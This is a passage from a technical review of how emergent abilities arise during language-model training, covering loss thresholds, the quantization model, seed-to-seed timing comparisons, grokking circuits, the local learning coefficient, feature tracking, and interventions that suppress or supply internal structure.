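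| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until the loss is about 2.2 |

For each task, the points from all three models fell on one curve, so a small model and a large one with the same loss performed about equally well. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

Du and colleagues also checked whether scoring had produced the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement means little. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that always gives the letter A 100% probability scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each letter 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its error without using the question.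 Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge, and the models reached that only after the threshold. For these two examinations, this is a good answer to the claim that continuous metrics remove the jump. The evidence is weaker for the mathematical problems, which they scored only by exact match.

Shared format doesn't fully explain the threshold either. RACE presents multiple-choice questions after worked examples, much as MMLU does, but performance on RACE improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tasks that improved late are simply harder.

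But the shared threshold is less striking than it sounds, because the four tasks are of only two kinds. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is the same kind of examination as MMLU. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained never rose clearly above chance on any of the four tasks, which leaves three training runs as the main evidence. The team saved checkpoints only about every 43 billion tokens. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curves bend there but don't jump.

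Using training loss as the axis raises a more basic doubt, because loss summarizes everything the model has learned about predicting text. If two tasks start to improve at the same loss, they may depend on one structure, or the model may have learned two separate skills at a similar stage of its general progress.

### Many small skills instead of one structure

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an account in which separate skills are the rule. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. It learns the most useful ones first. If k is a quantum's place in this order, the share of predictions that need it follows a power law:

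pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose each quantum, once learned, lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After the network has learned n quanta, the loss that further learning can still remove is proportional to the sum of pₖ over the quanta not yet learned, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. So the total loss falls along a smooth power law even though the network learns each quantum abruptly.

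Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task in which this happens. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the model must determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Some subtasks appear in the data much more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss declined smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues saw something similar in a small transformer that computed 16 output bits, each from its own set of three input bits. Although the outputs shared a format, a scoring rule and a level of difficulty, the model learned them at different times and in a different order with each seed.

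The quantization model also explains much of what Du and colleagues found without assuming any shared structure. In this model, networks learn quanta in a fixed order, so a network's loss determines how many quanta it has learned and which ones. Each skill then has its own loss threshold, which is the same for small and large networks.

These thresholds can lie very close together. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia models, and they suggest that the number of steps needed to learn quantum k may be proportional to 1/pₖ. If so, a quantum twice as far down the order as another, unrelated one needs 2.1 times as many steps, but the removable loss shrinks by less than 6% between the two. If the removable loss were 0.6 at that stage (an invented figure), the thresholds would be about 0.03 apart, and both would appear to be "about 2.2" on a plot of scores against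 loss. Plotting against loss makes models of different sizes comparable, but it places skills that a model learned at very different times close together.

The two pictures are compatible, since a structure that several tasks need is a quantum with many uses. But they make different predictions for a particular set of tasks. If the tasks share a structure, extra training examples of one task may teach the model that structure sooner, so that it also improves sooner on the others. If the tasks depend on separate quanta, the model should improve sooner only on the task with the extra examples. If chance delays the learning of a shared structure in one training run, the model should improve later than usual in that run on all the tasks that need it.

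Later work has tested the quantization model only in part. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to repeated data but does not test whether skills are discrete. Baherwani and colleagues see the sharp jumps they found on Pythia as support for the model, but a few abrupt skills do not show that all skills are abrupt, which Michaud and colleagues call their riskiest assumption. In real text, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. They attribute this to several quanta helping with the same prediction, though a smooth process would look much the same. They also say that some of the sharp drops they saw could be noise, and that several seeds per model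 size would give a better test.

Du and colleagues' loss threshold of 2.2 is hard to check on other models, because loss values aren't comparable between models that use different corpora or tokenizers. The Pythia models have many seeds and checkpoints, but they can't be used to test the threshold because even the largest performs no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

### Comparing dates across seeds

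The training step at which performance jumps can vary at random between seeds, and a researcher can use that variation to test whether jumps on different tasks share a cause. The invented numbers below give the step, in thousands, at which performance on each of three tasks jumped in ten training runs that differ only in their seed.

| Run | Turning statements into questions | Correcting verb endings | Two-digit addition |
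|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 23 |
| 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 7 | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 19 | 21 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Average | 16 | 17 | 16 |

Verb correction always jumps within 2,000 steps after the question task, whether that task jumps early or late, and the correlation between their jump dates across runs is 0.99. The correlation between the question task and addition is 0.03. Comparing average jump dates would hide this difference, because addition's average is closer to the question task's than verb correction's is. A researcher who had trained only run 6 or run 10 would also miss it, because all three tasks appear to jump together in those runs.

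This test needs at least about ten runs. With ten, the jump dates of two unrelated tasks will correlate beyond ±0.63 about 5% of the time, if the dates are roughly normally distributed. With three, the equivalent threshold is ±0.997. Runs in which a task never jumps are also useful, because tasks that need the same structure should tend to fail in the same runs. The researcher can rank these runs last and compare ranks instead of dates.

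A high correlation can still mislead if some seeds make the whole model learn faster or slower. Two of the ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had spikes in their loss, and their benchmark scores dropped sharply. Two such runs could make any pair of tasks look related, so the researcher should repeat the analysis without them. Learning one skill may also affect when the model learns an unrelated one. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "Domino" model in which a network starts to learn some skills just after it finishes others, so a delay in one would delay the next.

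The remedy is to include several controls and check that the grammar tasks agree with each other much more closely than with any control. Subtracting a control's date from the dates of both grammar tasks, to correct for a run's general speed, creates the same pattern the test is meant to detect. If three tasks have independent dates with equal spread, subtracting one date from the other two gives differences with a correlation of about 0.5.

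No published study appears to have made this comparison. Baherwani and colleagues came closest by dating jumps on several tasks for every Pythia seed, but they presented the results task by task and did not check whether a seed that was late on one task was also late on another. One could probably use their data to check this for simple skills such as repeating a string and completing a pattern. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* covers six model sizes but only three seeds. The dates of its hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps. Easy tasks came before hard ones every time, but this order is evidence about difficulty and doesn't show whether the tasks share a structure.

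The test also needs capabilities to emerge at different times in different runs. Rivière and Trott (2025) found in *Start Making Sense(s)* that the smallest Pythia model's ability to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words developed in much the same way with every seed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it, formed at nearly the same time with each of three seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that early changes in Pythia may be too consistent across seeds to reveal which of them are connected. When the timing varies this little, researchers have to create the variation, for example by making the relevant data rarer in some runs.

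### A transition in the relation between capabilities

Amin instead claims that the relation between two capabilities can change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. The main example pairs HellaSwag with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods. The two scores had a correlation of −0.989 across eight Pythia models, but a positive correlation among larger models from other families. Amin defines the coupling between the two as the change in the TruthfulQA score divided by the change in the HellaSwag score from one model size to the next. In most families, the coupling turned from negative to positive, at sizes ranging from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. The loss of the Pythia models closely followed a power law.

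HellaSwag scores generally rise with size, so the sign of the ratio depends on whether TruthfulQA scores rise or fall. A change of sign therefore mostly means that TruthfulQA scores got worse with size and then recovered. Researchers already knew of this U-shaped curve, as Amin acknowledges, which makes the result much less surprising. For pairs of benchmarks that don't include TruthfulQA, the ratio stays positive at nearly every size. The correlation of −0.989 is weak evidence of a connection, because any two scores that drift steadily in opposite directions across eight models will have a correlation near −1. It also fits poorly with the claimed turning point of 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, because the two scores should rise together above that size, and two of the eight models are larger.

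The change is also not sudden. In Amin's formula, the coupling is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of model size to critical size, so it crosses zero as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. No task improves abruptly either, so the finding would not meet the sudden-improvement or the simultaneous-gains criterion. The relationship between capabilities can change even when the loss is smooth, but showing this would take many seeds at each model size. If the two capabilities compete in small models, then among runs of the same small size, those with higher HellaSwag scores should have lower TruthfulQA scores, and the pattern should reverse among runs of the same larger size.

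## Finding and measuring the structural change

Control tasks and repeated runs can show that several gains share a cause, but not what that cause is. To show that a capability meets the structure criterion, a researcher has to identify what the model learned, measure it, and show that the capability rose as the model learned it.

### Three meanings of "structure"

In English, "keys" takes "are" and "key" takes "is", which is a pattern in the data. A model that reliably writes "the keys are" has this pattern in its outputs. The internal structure is whatever arrangement of weights and attention carries the subject's plural number to the verb's position.

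The 2025 definition concerns the pattern in the data, but Lubana and colleagues mostly measured model outputs. This is reasonable, since learning a rule should change what a model produces. However, a model that has memorised its training sentences gives the same answers on them as one that has learned the rule. New sentences can distinguish the two models only if they differ enough from the training sentences.

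Internal evidence helps to tell such models apart and can reveal a structure that is forming while the outputs are still poor. But an internal change alone does not show that a model has learned a new pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, cites a case in which an algorithm stayed the same during training while different components took over running it.

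### From a guess to an order parameter

The researcher first lists what the tasks that improved together have in common. For example, turning statements into questions and correcting verb endings both depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. The two tasks may also share an answer format, a typical sentence length and a vocabulary. Each of these could also explain why the tasks improved together, so the researcher should measure them too.

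The researcher next defines an order parameter, a number near 0 in a model without the structure and near 1 in a model with it. For subject-verb agreement, the researcher could use sentences with made-up nouns, such as "The blickets near the door are/is", so that the model cannot rely on familiar phrases. If q is the correct verb's share of the total probability the model gives the two verbs, then m = 2q − 1 is 0 for a model with no preference and 1 for a model that is always certain and correct.

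The order parameter must not reuse the task score. If it shares test items, an answer format or a scoring rule with the tasks, it will jump when the task score does, whatever the cause. For that reason, a test that asks the model to correct verb endings would be a poor order parameter here.

Finally, the researcher measures the order parameter at every checkpoint and compares its timing with the capability's. A simple correlation between the two curves is nearly useless, because most measures of what a model has learned rise during training. For example, a score that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through ten checkpoints has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight line rising from the first checkpoint to the last. Comparing the timing across runs with different seeds is more informative. If the two changes are linked, the order parameter should reach a given level later in runs where the capability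 appears later.

### Modular addition, a case with a known mechanism

Researchers have carried out this procedure most fully on a small network that they decoded almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Such a rapid improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

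The trained model treats numbers as angles, much like hours on a clock face. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. The model combines the sines and cosines of the two input angles to get those of their sum, and then scores each possible answer c:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here αₖ is the weight of frequency k. The cosine is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise, but a single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. An answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. If both frequencies have weight 1, the right answer scores 2 and this wrong one about 0.01.

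The main model used five frequencies, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any of the five from the outputs raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was making the model's predictions worse.

Nanda and colleagues then applied two progress measures, which are numbers that change smoothly as a mechanism forms, to the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its outputs. It falls as the circuit, the set of components that carries out the algorithm, gets better at the task. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five leaves them mostly intact, and a rise in excluded loss means the model has begun to rely on the circuit.

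| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit therefore formed over thousands of epochs in which the test score hardly moved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later jump to weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers. Until then, they add noise to the model's output on unseen pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump at the point where the circuit becomes competitive with the memorised solution. In the two-layer networks analysed in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular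 Addition* (2026), training also ends with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the algorithm does not use.

Four more runs with different seeds produced the same algorithm, using three or four frequencies each. All five runs finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, although the later phases came at different times. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

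The main weakness of these measures is how much a researcher must know to build them. The five frequencies come from the finished model, and models trained from other seeds use different ones. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest, but the measure would still apply only to this kind of task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a measure of how few frequencies dominate works well for modular addition, but that even multiplication needs a different measure.

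### Must the structure appear suddenly?

The phrase "directly correlates" is hard to apply to modular addition. The criterion links sudden progress in the capability to the learning of a regularity, but it doesn't specify whether that learning must also be sudden. If it must, modular addition fails the criterion, even though researchers know the source of the gain better here than in almost any other network.

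The verdict would also depend on the choice of measure. Nanda and colleagues tracked the Gini coefficient, which here measures how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. It rose sharply during cleanup, largely because everything other than the circuit was being removed. The circuit itself had formed earlier, but a researcher with only this curve would have concluded that it appeared together with the capability.

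A gradual structure should therefore be allowed to count, but one that grows throughout training can be matched with any jump along the way. A reasonable extra condition is that the capability rises at about the same level of the order parameter in every run, even if the runs reach that level thousands of steps apart. The order parameter must also change considerably over that stretch of training, since a nearly constant number would meet the condition trivially.

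In modular addition, accuracy depends on the circuit's strength relative to the noise from memorisation. A gradual increase in this ratio can produce a steep rise in accuracy, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the circuit gives the correct answer a lead of s over the other 112 possible answers, and memorisation adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Accuracy is then under 10% at s = 1, about 30% at s = 2 and about 90% at s = 4.

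Lubana and colleagues warn against applying explanations of grokking to their experiments. Their model rarely meets the same sentence twice, so it has no separate phase of perfect memorisation and no gap between training and test performance. The warning is fair for the cleanup phase, but sudden improvement does not depend on memorisation. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with fresh examples at every step, there was no grokking, but the loss still fell sharply, at different times for different digits of the answer. Grokking appeared when they limited the training set to 700 examples.

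They published loss curves but no progress measures for the fresh-data runs, so it remains unclear whether a circuit grew slowly before each drop. Barez and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to training large language models.

### The focus of attention

Attention patterns are easier to measure than a complete circuit. For each token, an attention head spreads weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to 1, over the tokens it can draw on. The entropy of these weights measures how focused the head is:

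H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

If a head can attend to 100 tokens, its entropy H is 4.61 when the weights are all equal, 0.69 when it attends equally to only two tokens, and 0 when it attends to only one. A fall in entropy means that the head has become more selective, but the selection may be useless. For example, a head that always attends only to the first token has an entropy of 0 whatever the text contains.

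It is better to measure how closely the attention matches a pattern that the structure requires. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, did this for a single attention layer that had to output, at each position, the token before it. They described the attention as a mixture of two patterns, with an order parameter for each:

attention = c₁ × (equal weight on all tokens) + c₂ × (all weight on the previous token)

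They also multiply each pattern by a constant that depends on the sequence length. Their scaling axis was the number of training examples. With softmax, the standard function for turning attention scores into weights, the layer attended to all tokens equally until it had about 300 examples. The best solution then switched abruptly to copying, and the loss dropped. With linear attention, a simpler variant without softmax, the layer first learned to attend to everything, through a continuous transition, and then shifted gradually towards copying. Lavie and colleagues derived both results mathematically and confirmed them by ordinary training.

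Both versions learned the same pattern from the same data, but only one learned it abruptly. Abruptness can therefore depend on a detail of the architecture, which is another reason not to require a sudden structural change. The experiment is much simpler than a language model, and its designers knew the correct attention pattern in advance. In a larger model, many heads may also share the work. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed the same behaviour and only their combined effect rose sharply, so a researcher who looked at one head would have seen no transition.

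### How tightly the data constrain the weights

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, does not require a guess about the structure. It measures how much freedom the weights have near a given solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Take a model with two parameters, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value, the disc becomes a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is one half. A model with d fully constrained parameters has λ = d/2. A lower value means that the solution leaves more freedom and is simpler in that sense. In a real network the volume is far too complicated to compute, so researchers let the weights wander at random near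 a checkpoint and estimate λ from how much the loss increases.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the LLC in small networks that learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while training accuracy stayed the same and accuracy on unseen pairs increased sharply. Although they estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, it showed a change that training accuracy did not. The average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, followed the LLC through the transition but then began to rise while the LLC kept falling.

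The averaged curves cannot show whether the two changes coincide within each run. The evidence that the LLC falls is the measured curve, because the paper's theory supports a fall less strongly than it seems to. For a network with K hidden units and modulus p, the formula for a memorising solution gives an LLC of at most pK/2, and the general formula for the later solution gives K(3p − 1)/2, about three times as large. These formulas alone would predict a rise. They are not strictly comparable, because the first treats part of the network as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also allow for a later solution that uses fewer distinct hidden units than the network has, but it would have to use less than about a third of them to bring the LLC below the memorising maximum.

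Estimating the LLC is also delicate. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on the same kind of addition, and only 168 grokked. He tested whether the time from memorising to grokking depended on the change in free energy, a quantity that combines the loss and the LLC. The trend had the expected direction but fitted the data poorly. In a second toy model, the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

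The random search needed separate tuning for each experiment, with step sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. Its estimates for polynomial models were below the theoretical value. A likely cause is that high powers of numbers between −1 and 1 are close to zero, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss and appear free in the search. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to different polynomials coinciding on a limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials cannot agree on an entire interval.

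Another limitation of the LLC in language models is that it can detect a change without identifying it. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used it to study a small language model and found five stages of training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that in the first four, the model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer combinations, and then formed two kinds of specialised attention head, one after the other. Nobody had determined the main changes in the fifth stage. For the structure criterion, a stage like the fifth is only a reason to look further.

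Researchers can look further by estimating the LLC for one attention head at a time. Barez and colleagues describe a study of a two-layer transformer in which heads with the same role had similar LLC curves, which led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described before. The estimates take a lot of computation, and so far researchers have made them only for toy models.

### Following features across checkpoints

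Researchers can identify what changed by measuring the model's features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. To find features, they train a sparse dictionary, a second network that rebuilds the activity at each token from a few entries in a long list. A dictionary trained on one checkpoint fits another badly, because the model may later represent the same thing in a different direction. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for several checkpoints together, with a separate direction for each entry at each checkpoint.

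Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three language models, each with about a billion parameters. For the Pythia model, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training to more than 90% after 4 billion. They then estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if a feature were switched off, and divided each feature's total effect among three checkpoints:

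| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model generally shifted from features for particular word pieces to features for grammatical classes. This shift comes closer to meeting the structure criterion than a rise in accuracy does, because it suggests what the model came to rely on. But new features kept gaining importance between 4 and 286 billion tokens, when accuracy had levelled off. Because features change all the time, a change that coincides with a jump in performance means little unless features change less when performance is flat.

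The timing evidence is weak for other reasons too. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at which performance and internal activity had already shifted, which partly guarantees that the two match. Accuracy rose over a 31-fold increase in training data, and three checkpoints are too few to show how abruptly a feature appeared during that increase. Pythia's learning rate also stopped rising in this period, which may have affected both the features and the accuracy.

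The percentages also ignore the direction of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 50% for each checkpoint. The effects are gradient-based estimates, which do not guarantee that a feature has a causal role. People labeled the features by reading the passages that activated each one most, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective.

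### Grading the evidence

The following grades apply before any intervention on the model:

- **Strong evidence:** The researcher fixed the order parameter in advance, if necessary with the help of a separate training run, and it shares no items or scoring with the tasks. In ten or more runs, the capability rises at about the same level of the order parameter, whether that comes early or late. Measures of the rival guesses do not fit as well, and an internal measure agrees with the one based on outputs.
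- **Weak evidence:** The order parameter and the capability change together in a single run, or the researcher derived the measure from the run that it is meant to explain. A turn in the LLC that nobody has identified belongs here, as does a feature that becomes important somewhere between two distant checkpoints.
- **No evidence:** Both curves simply rise during training, or the order parameter is the task score in another form. A fall in attention entropy does not count if nobody has checked what the head attends to. Neither does an internal change that is just as large when the capability is not improving.

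## Testing whether the structure causes the gain

If a capability rises at the same level of an order parameter in every run, the two are closely linked, but both may follow from a third change. Suppose that a model starts to track word order more precisely. This lets its attention heads find a verb's subject, and it also lets the model learn common phrases such as "one of the". The model's attention to subjects would rise together with its score on a grammar test in every run, even if the score depended only on the phrases. This case would meet the 2025 definition, which no longer requires the structure to be "instrumental". To rule out such a case, a researcher has to change the structure and test whether the capability changes too.

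There are three tests:

- **Blocking:** Prevent the structure from forming during training. If the capability depends on it, the capability should appear late or not at all.
- **Supplying:** Give the model the structure early. If the lack of it was holding the capability back, the capability should arrive early too.
- **Specificity:** Measure tasks that don't need the structure. Neither blocking nor supplying it should affect them much.

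If a model loses the gain when the structure is blocked, that is weak evidence that the structure causes the gain unless the researcher also checks that other capabilities are intact, because a damaged model does worse at many things. If supplying the structure doesn't produce the gain, the result is also hard to interpret, because the capability may need several components and the researcher may have supplied only one.

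Removing a component from a finished model is easier, but it shows whether the finished model relies on the component, not whether the model needed it to learn. It can also miss a component's role when other components can do the same job. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied a small transformer with eight attention heads in its second layer. Removing any one of these heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, yet the strongest head on its own reached 98% accuracy.

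### Blocking grammatical attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some attention heads in such models link grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". Chen and colleagues blocked this structure, which they call syntactic attention structure.

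Chen and colleagues measured it by checking how well attention alone reveals the grammar of a sentence. In a standard grammatical analysis, nearly every word has a parent, the word it depends on. For each head, they took the word with the strongest attention link to a given word, in either direction, as the guess at its parent. They picked the best head for each type of grammatical relation and calculated the share of correct guesses in 1,000 newspaper documents. This share is the unlabeled attachment score.

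The capability was measured with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the correct sentence is "These patients do respect themselves" and the incorrect one ends in "himself" instead. The model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

With all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off, and the BLiMP score rose sharply soon afterwards. Both rises were still abrupt when measured with continuous metrics. But among 25 finished BERT models from another project, those with higher attachment scores did not have higher BLiMP scores. This doesn't rule out a causal link, because all 25 models may have had enough of the structure that more would not have raised their BLiMP scores.

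Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words x and y. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from x to y in any head, plus the largest from y to x. A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and models get some extra training on each task before they are tested on it.

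| Steps | Grammatical attention | Usual loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | Suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | Promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| 300,000 | Unchanged | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 300,000 | Suppressed | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 300,000 | Promoted | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Under suppression, neither the attachment score nor the BLiMP score clearly showed its usual sharp rise. The loss was also higher, so the lower BLiMP score could reflect a worse model overall. Comparing the suppressed models at 300,000 steps with the ordinary ones at 100,000 is fairer, because their losses were almost the same. Their GLUE scores were also nearly equal, at 0.73 and 0.74, but the suppressed models scored 0.12 lower on BLiMP. This suggests that suppression harmed grammar in particular. The evidence is limited, because the BLiMP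 score of 0.62 has a standard error of 0.05 and the extra training for GLUE may have repaired some of the damage.

The penalty may also have affected more than grammar, because grammatically linked words are often close together and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Penalising attention between equally close words with no grammatical link would show how much this general loss of attention to nearby words matters. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

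Promoting the structure made it form earlier, and the BLiMP score still rose after it had formed. This supports a causal link between the two, since the order stayed the same when the timing changed. But promotion made the final loss much worse and hardly changed the final BLiMP score, so learning more of the structure than a model normally does seems to add little.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure for only the first 3,000 steps, it later formed faster and more strongly than usual. When they suppressed it for much longer, the sharp rise never came. They think the structure competes with another strategy, which relies on more distant words and which the suppressed models began to learn around step 6,000. A researcher who blocks a structure only briefly could therefore see the capability arrive sooner and wrongly conclude that the structure was harmful or irrelevant.

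### A case in which matching dates misled

Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, form at about the time in-context learning improves. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) suggested that they cause much of that improvement. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this by suppressing copying in a model with one billion parameters. They trained it on ordinary text but left a token out of the loss whenever the model could have predicted it by copying from earlier text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

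At the end of training, the model with suppressed copying was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than an ordinary model. To test whether training on fewer tokens caused the drop, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with suppressed copying.

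They then used 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The two models began to improve on these tasks at similar points in training. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples in the prompt, average accuracy at the end of training was 22.1% for the model with suppressed copying and 15.1% for the other. In ordinary training, this kind of in-context learning appears together with copying, but it does not seem to depend on copying appearing suddenly.

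The block was incomplete, because one head still strongly matched repeated text. Accuracy also stayed low on many of the tasks. The main comparison used one seed, but two more seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues supplied a structure to partly trained Pythia models from the same runs in which they had found when the jumps occurred. On four simple tasks, the probability of the correct token jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The tasks were repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people receives something in a sentence.

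To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching, copying an internal quantity from one run or checkpoint into another to see whether the output changes. A head's output is the product SV, where S contains its attention weights and V contains the information it can collect from each token. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded the head's weights, S′. They then ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing SV with S′V, and measured how much the probability of the correct token changed.

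After doing this for each head separately, they selected the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced the attention weights of all 16 at once. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer heads recovered less. In the string task, for example, the model needed both a head that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the token it had to copy.

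Before selecting the 16 heads, Baherwani and colleagues removed attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Many of the highest-ranked heads in early checkpoints were sinks or were turning into them, so they discarded any head whose attention to the first token had increased from every position in the prompt. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), which examines three models with about a billion parameters each, supports treating sinks separately because it finds that they can outrank the heads that carry out the task.

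But the discarded sink heads had ranked highly because patching them made the correct answer more likely. Removing them also makes the remaining patterns easier to interpret, so the filter partly explains the finding that readable attention patterns accompany each jump. Comparing results with and without these heads would show how much of the gain they account for.

### Heads chosen on the prompt they explain

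Baherwani and colleagues ranked the heads by their effect on one prompt, then used the same prompt to show the combined effect. This favours a large result. Suppose that 200 heads have random effects on a prompt, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the effects add up. The 16 largest will total about 30. On a new prompt, the same 16 heads will total about 0, give or take 4, as would 16 heads picked at random.

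The patching result therefore needs two controls. The first is to patch several random sets of 16 heads that are not sinks, preferably from the same layers as the selected heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares its causal results with four to eight random sets because one is not enough. The second control is to choose the heads using some prompts and test them on others.

Baherwani and colleagues report neither. In a related check in their appendix, they selected 16 heads separately for different string-copying prompts and counted how many heads the selections shared. In seven of the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts had an average of 6 heads in common, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. In one model the figure was only 2. The overlap makes it unlikely that the selection is entirely due to chance, but it doesn't show how much the heads chosen on one prompt would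 improve the answer to another.

Even with these controls, the patch would supply more than a component of the model. When the later checkpoint repeats a string, its attention already points to the token that comes next, so copying that attention into the earlier checkpoint reveals where the answer is. That attention also depends on everything the later checkpoint computed in the layers below. The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could use the right attention pattern if it had one, but not that its attention heads were at fault, since the layers below may not yet have given them the inputs they needed.

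### Supplying attention during training

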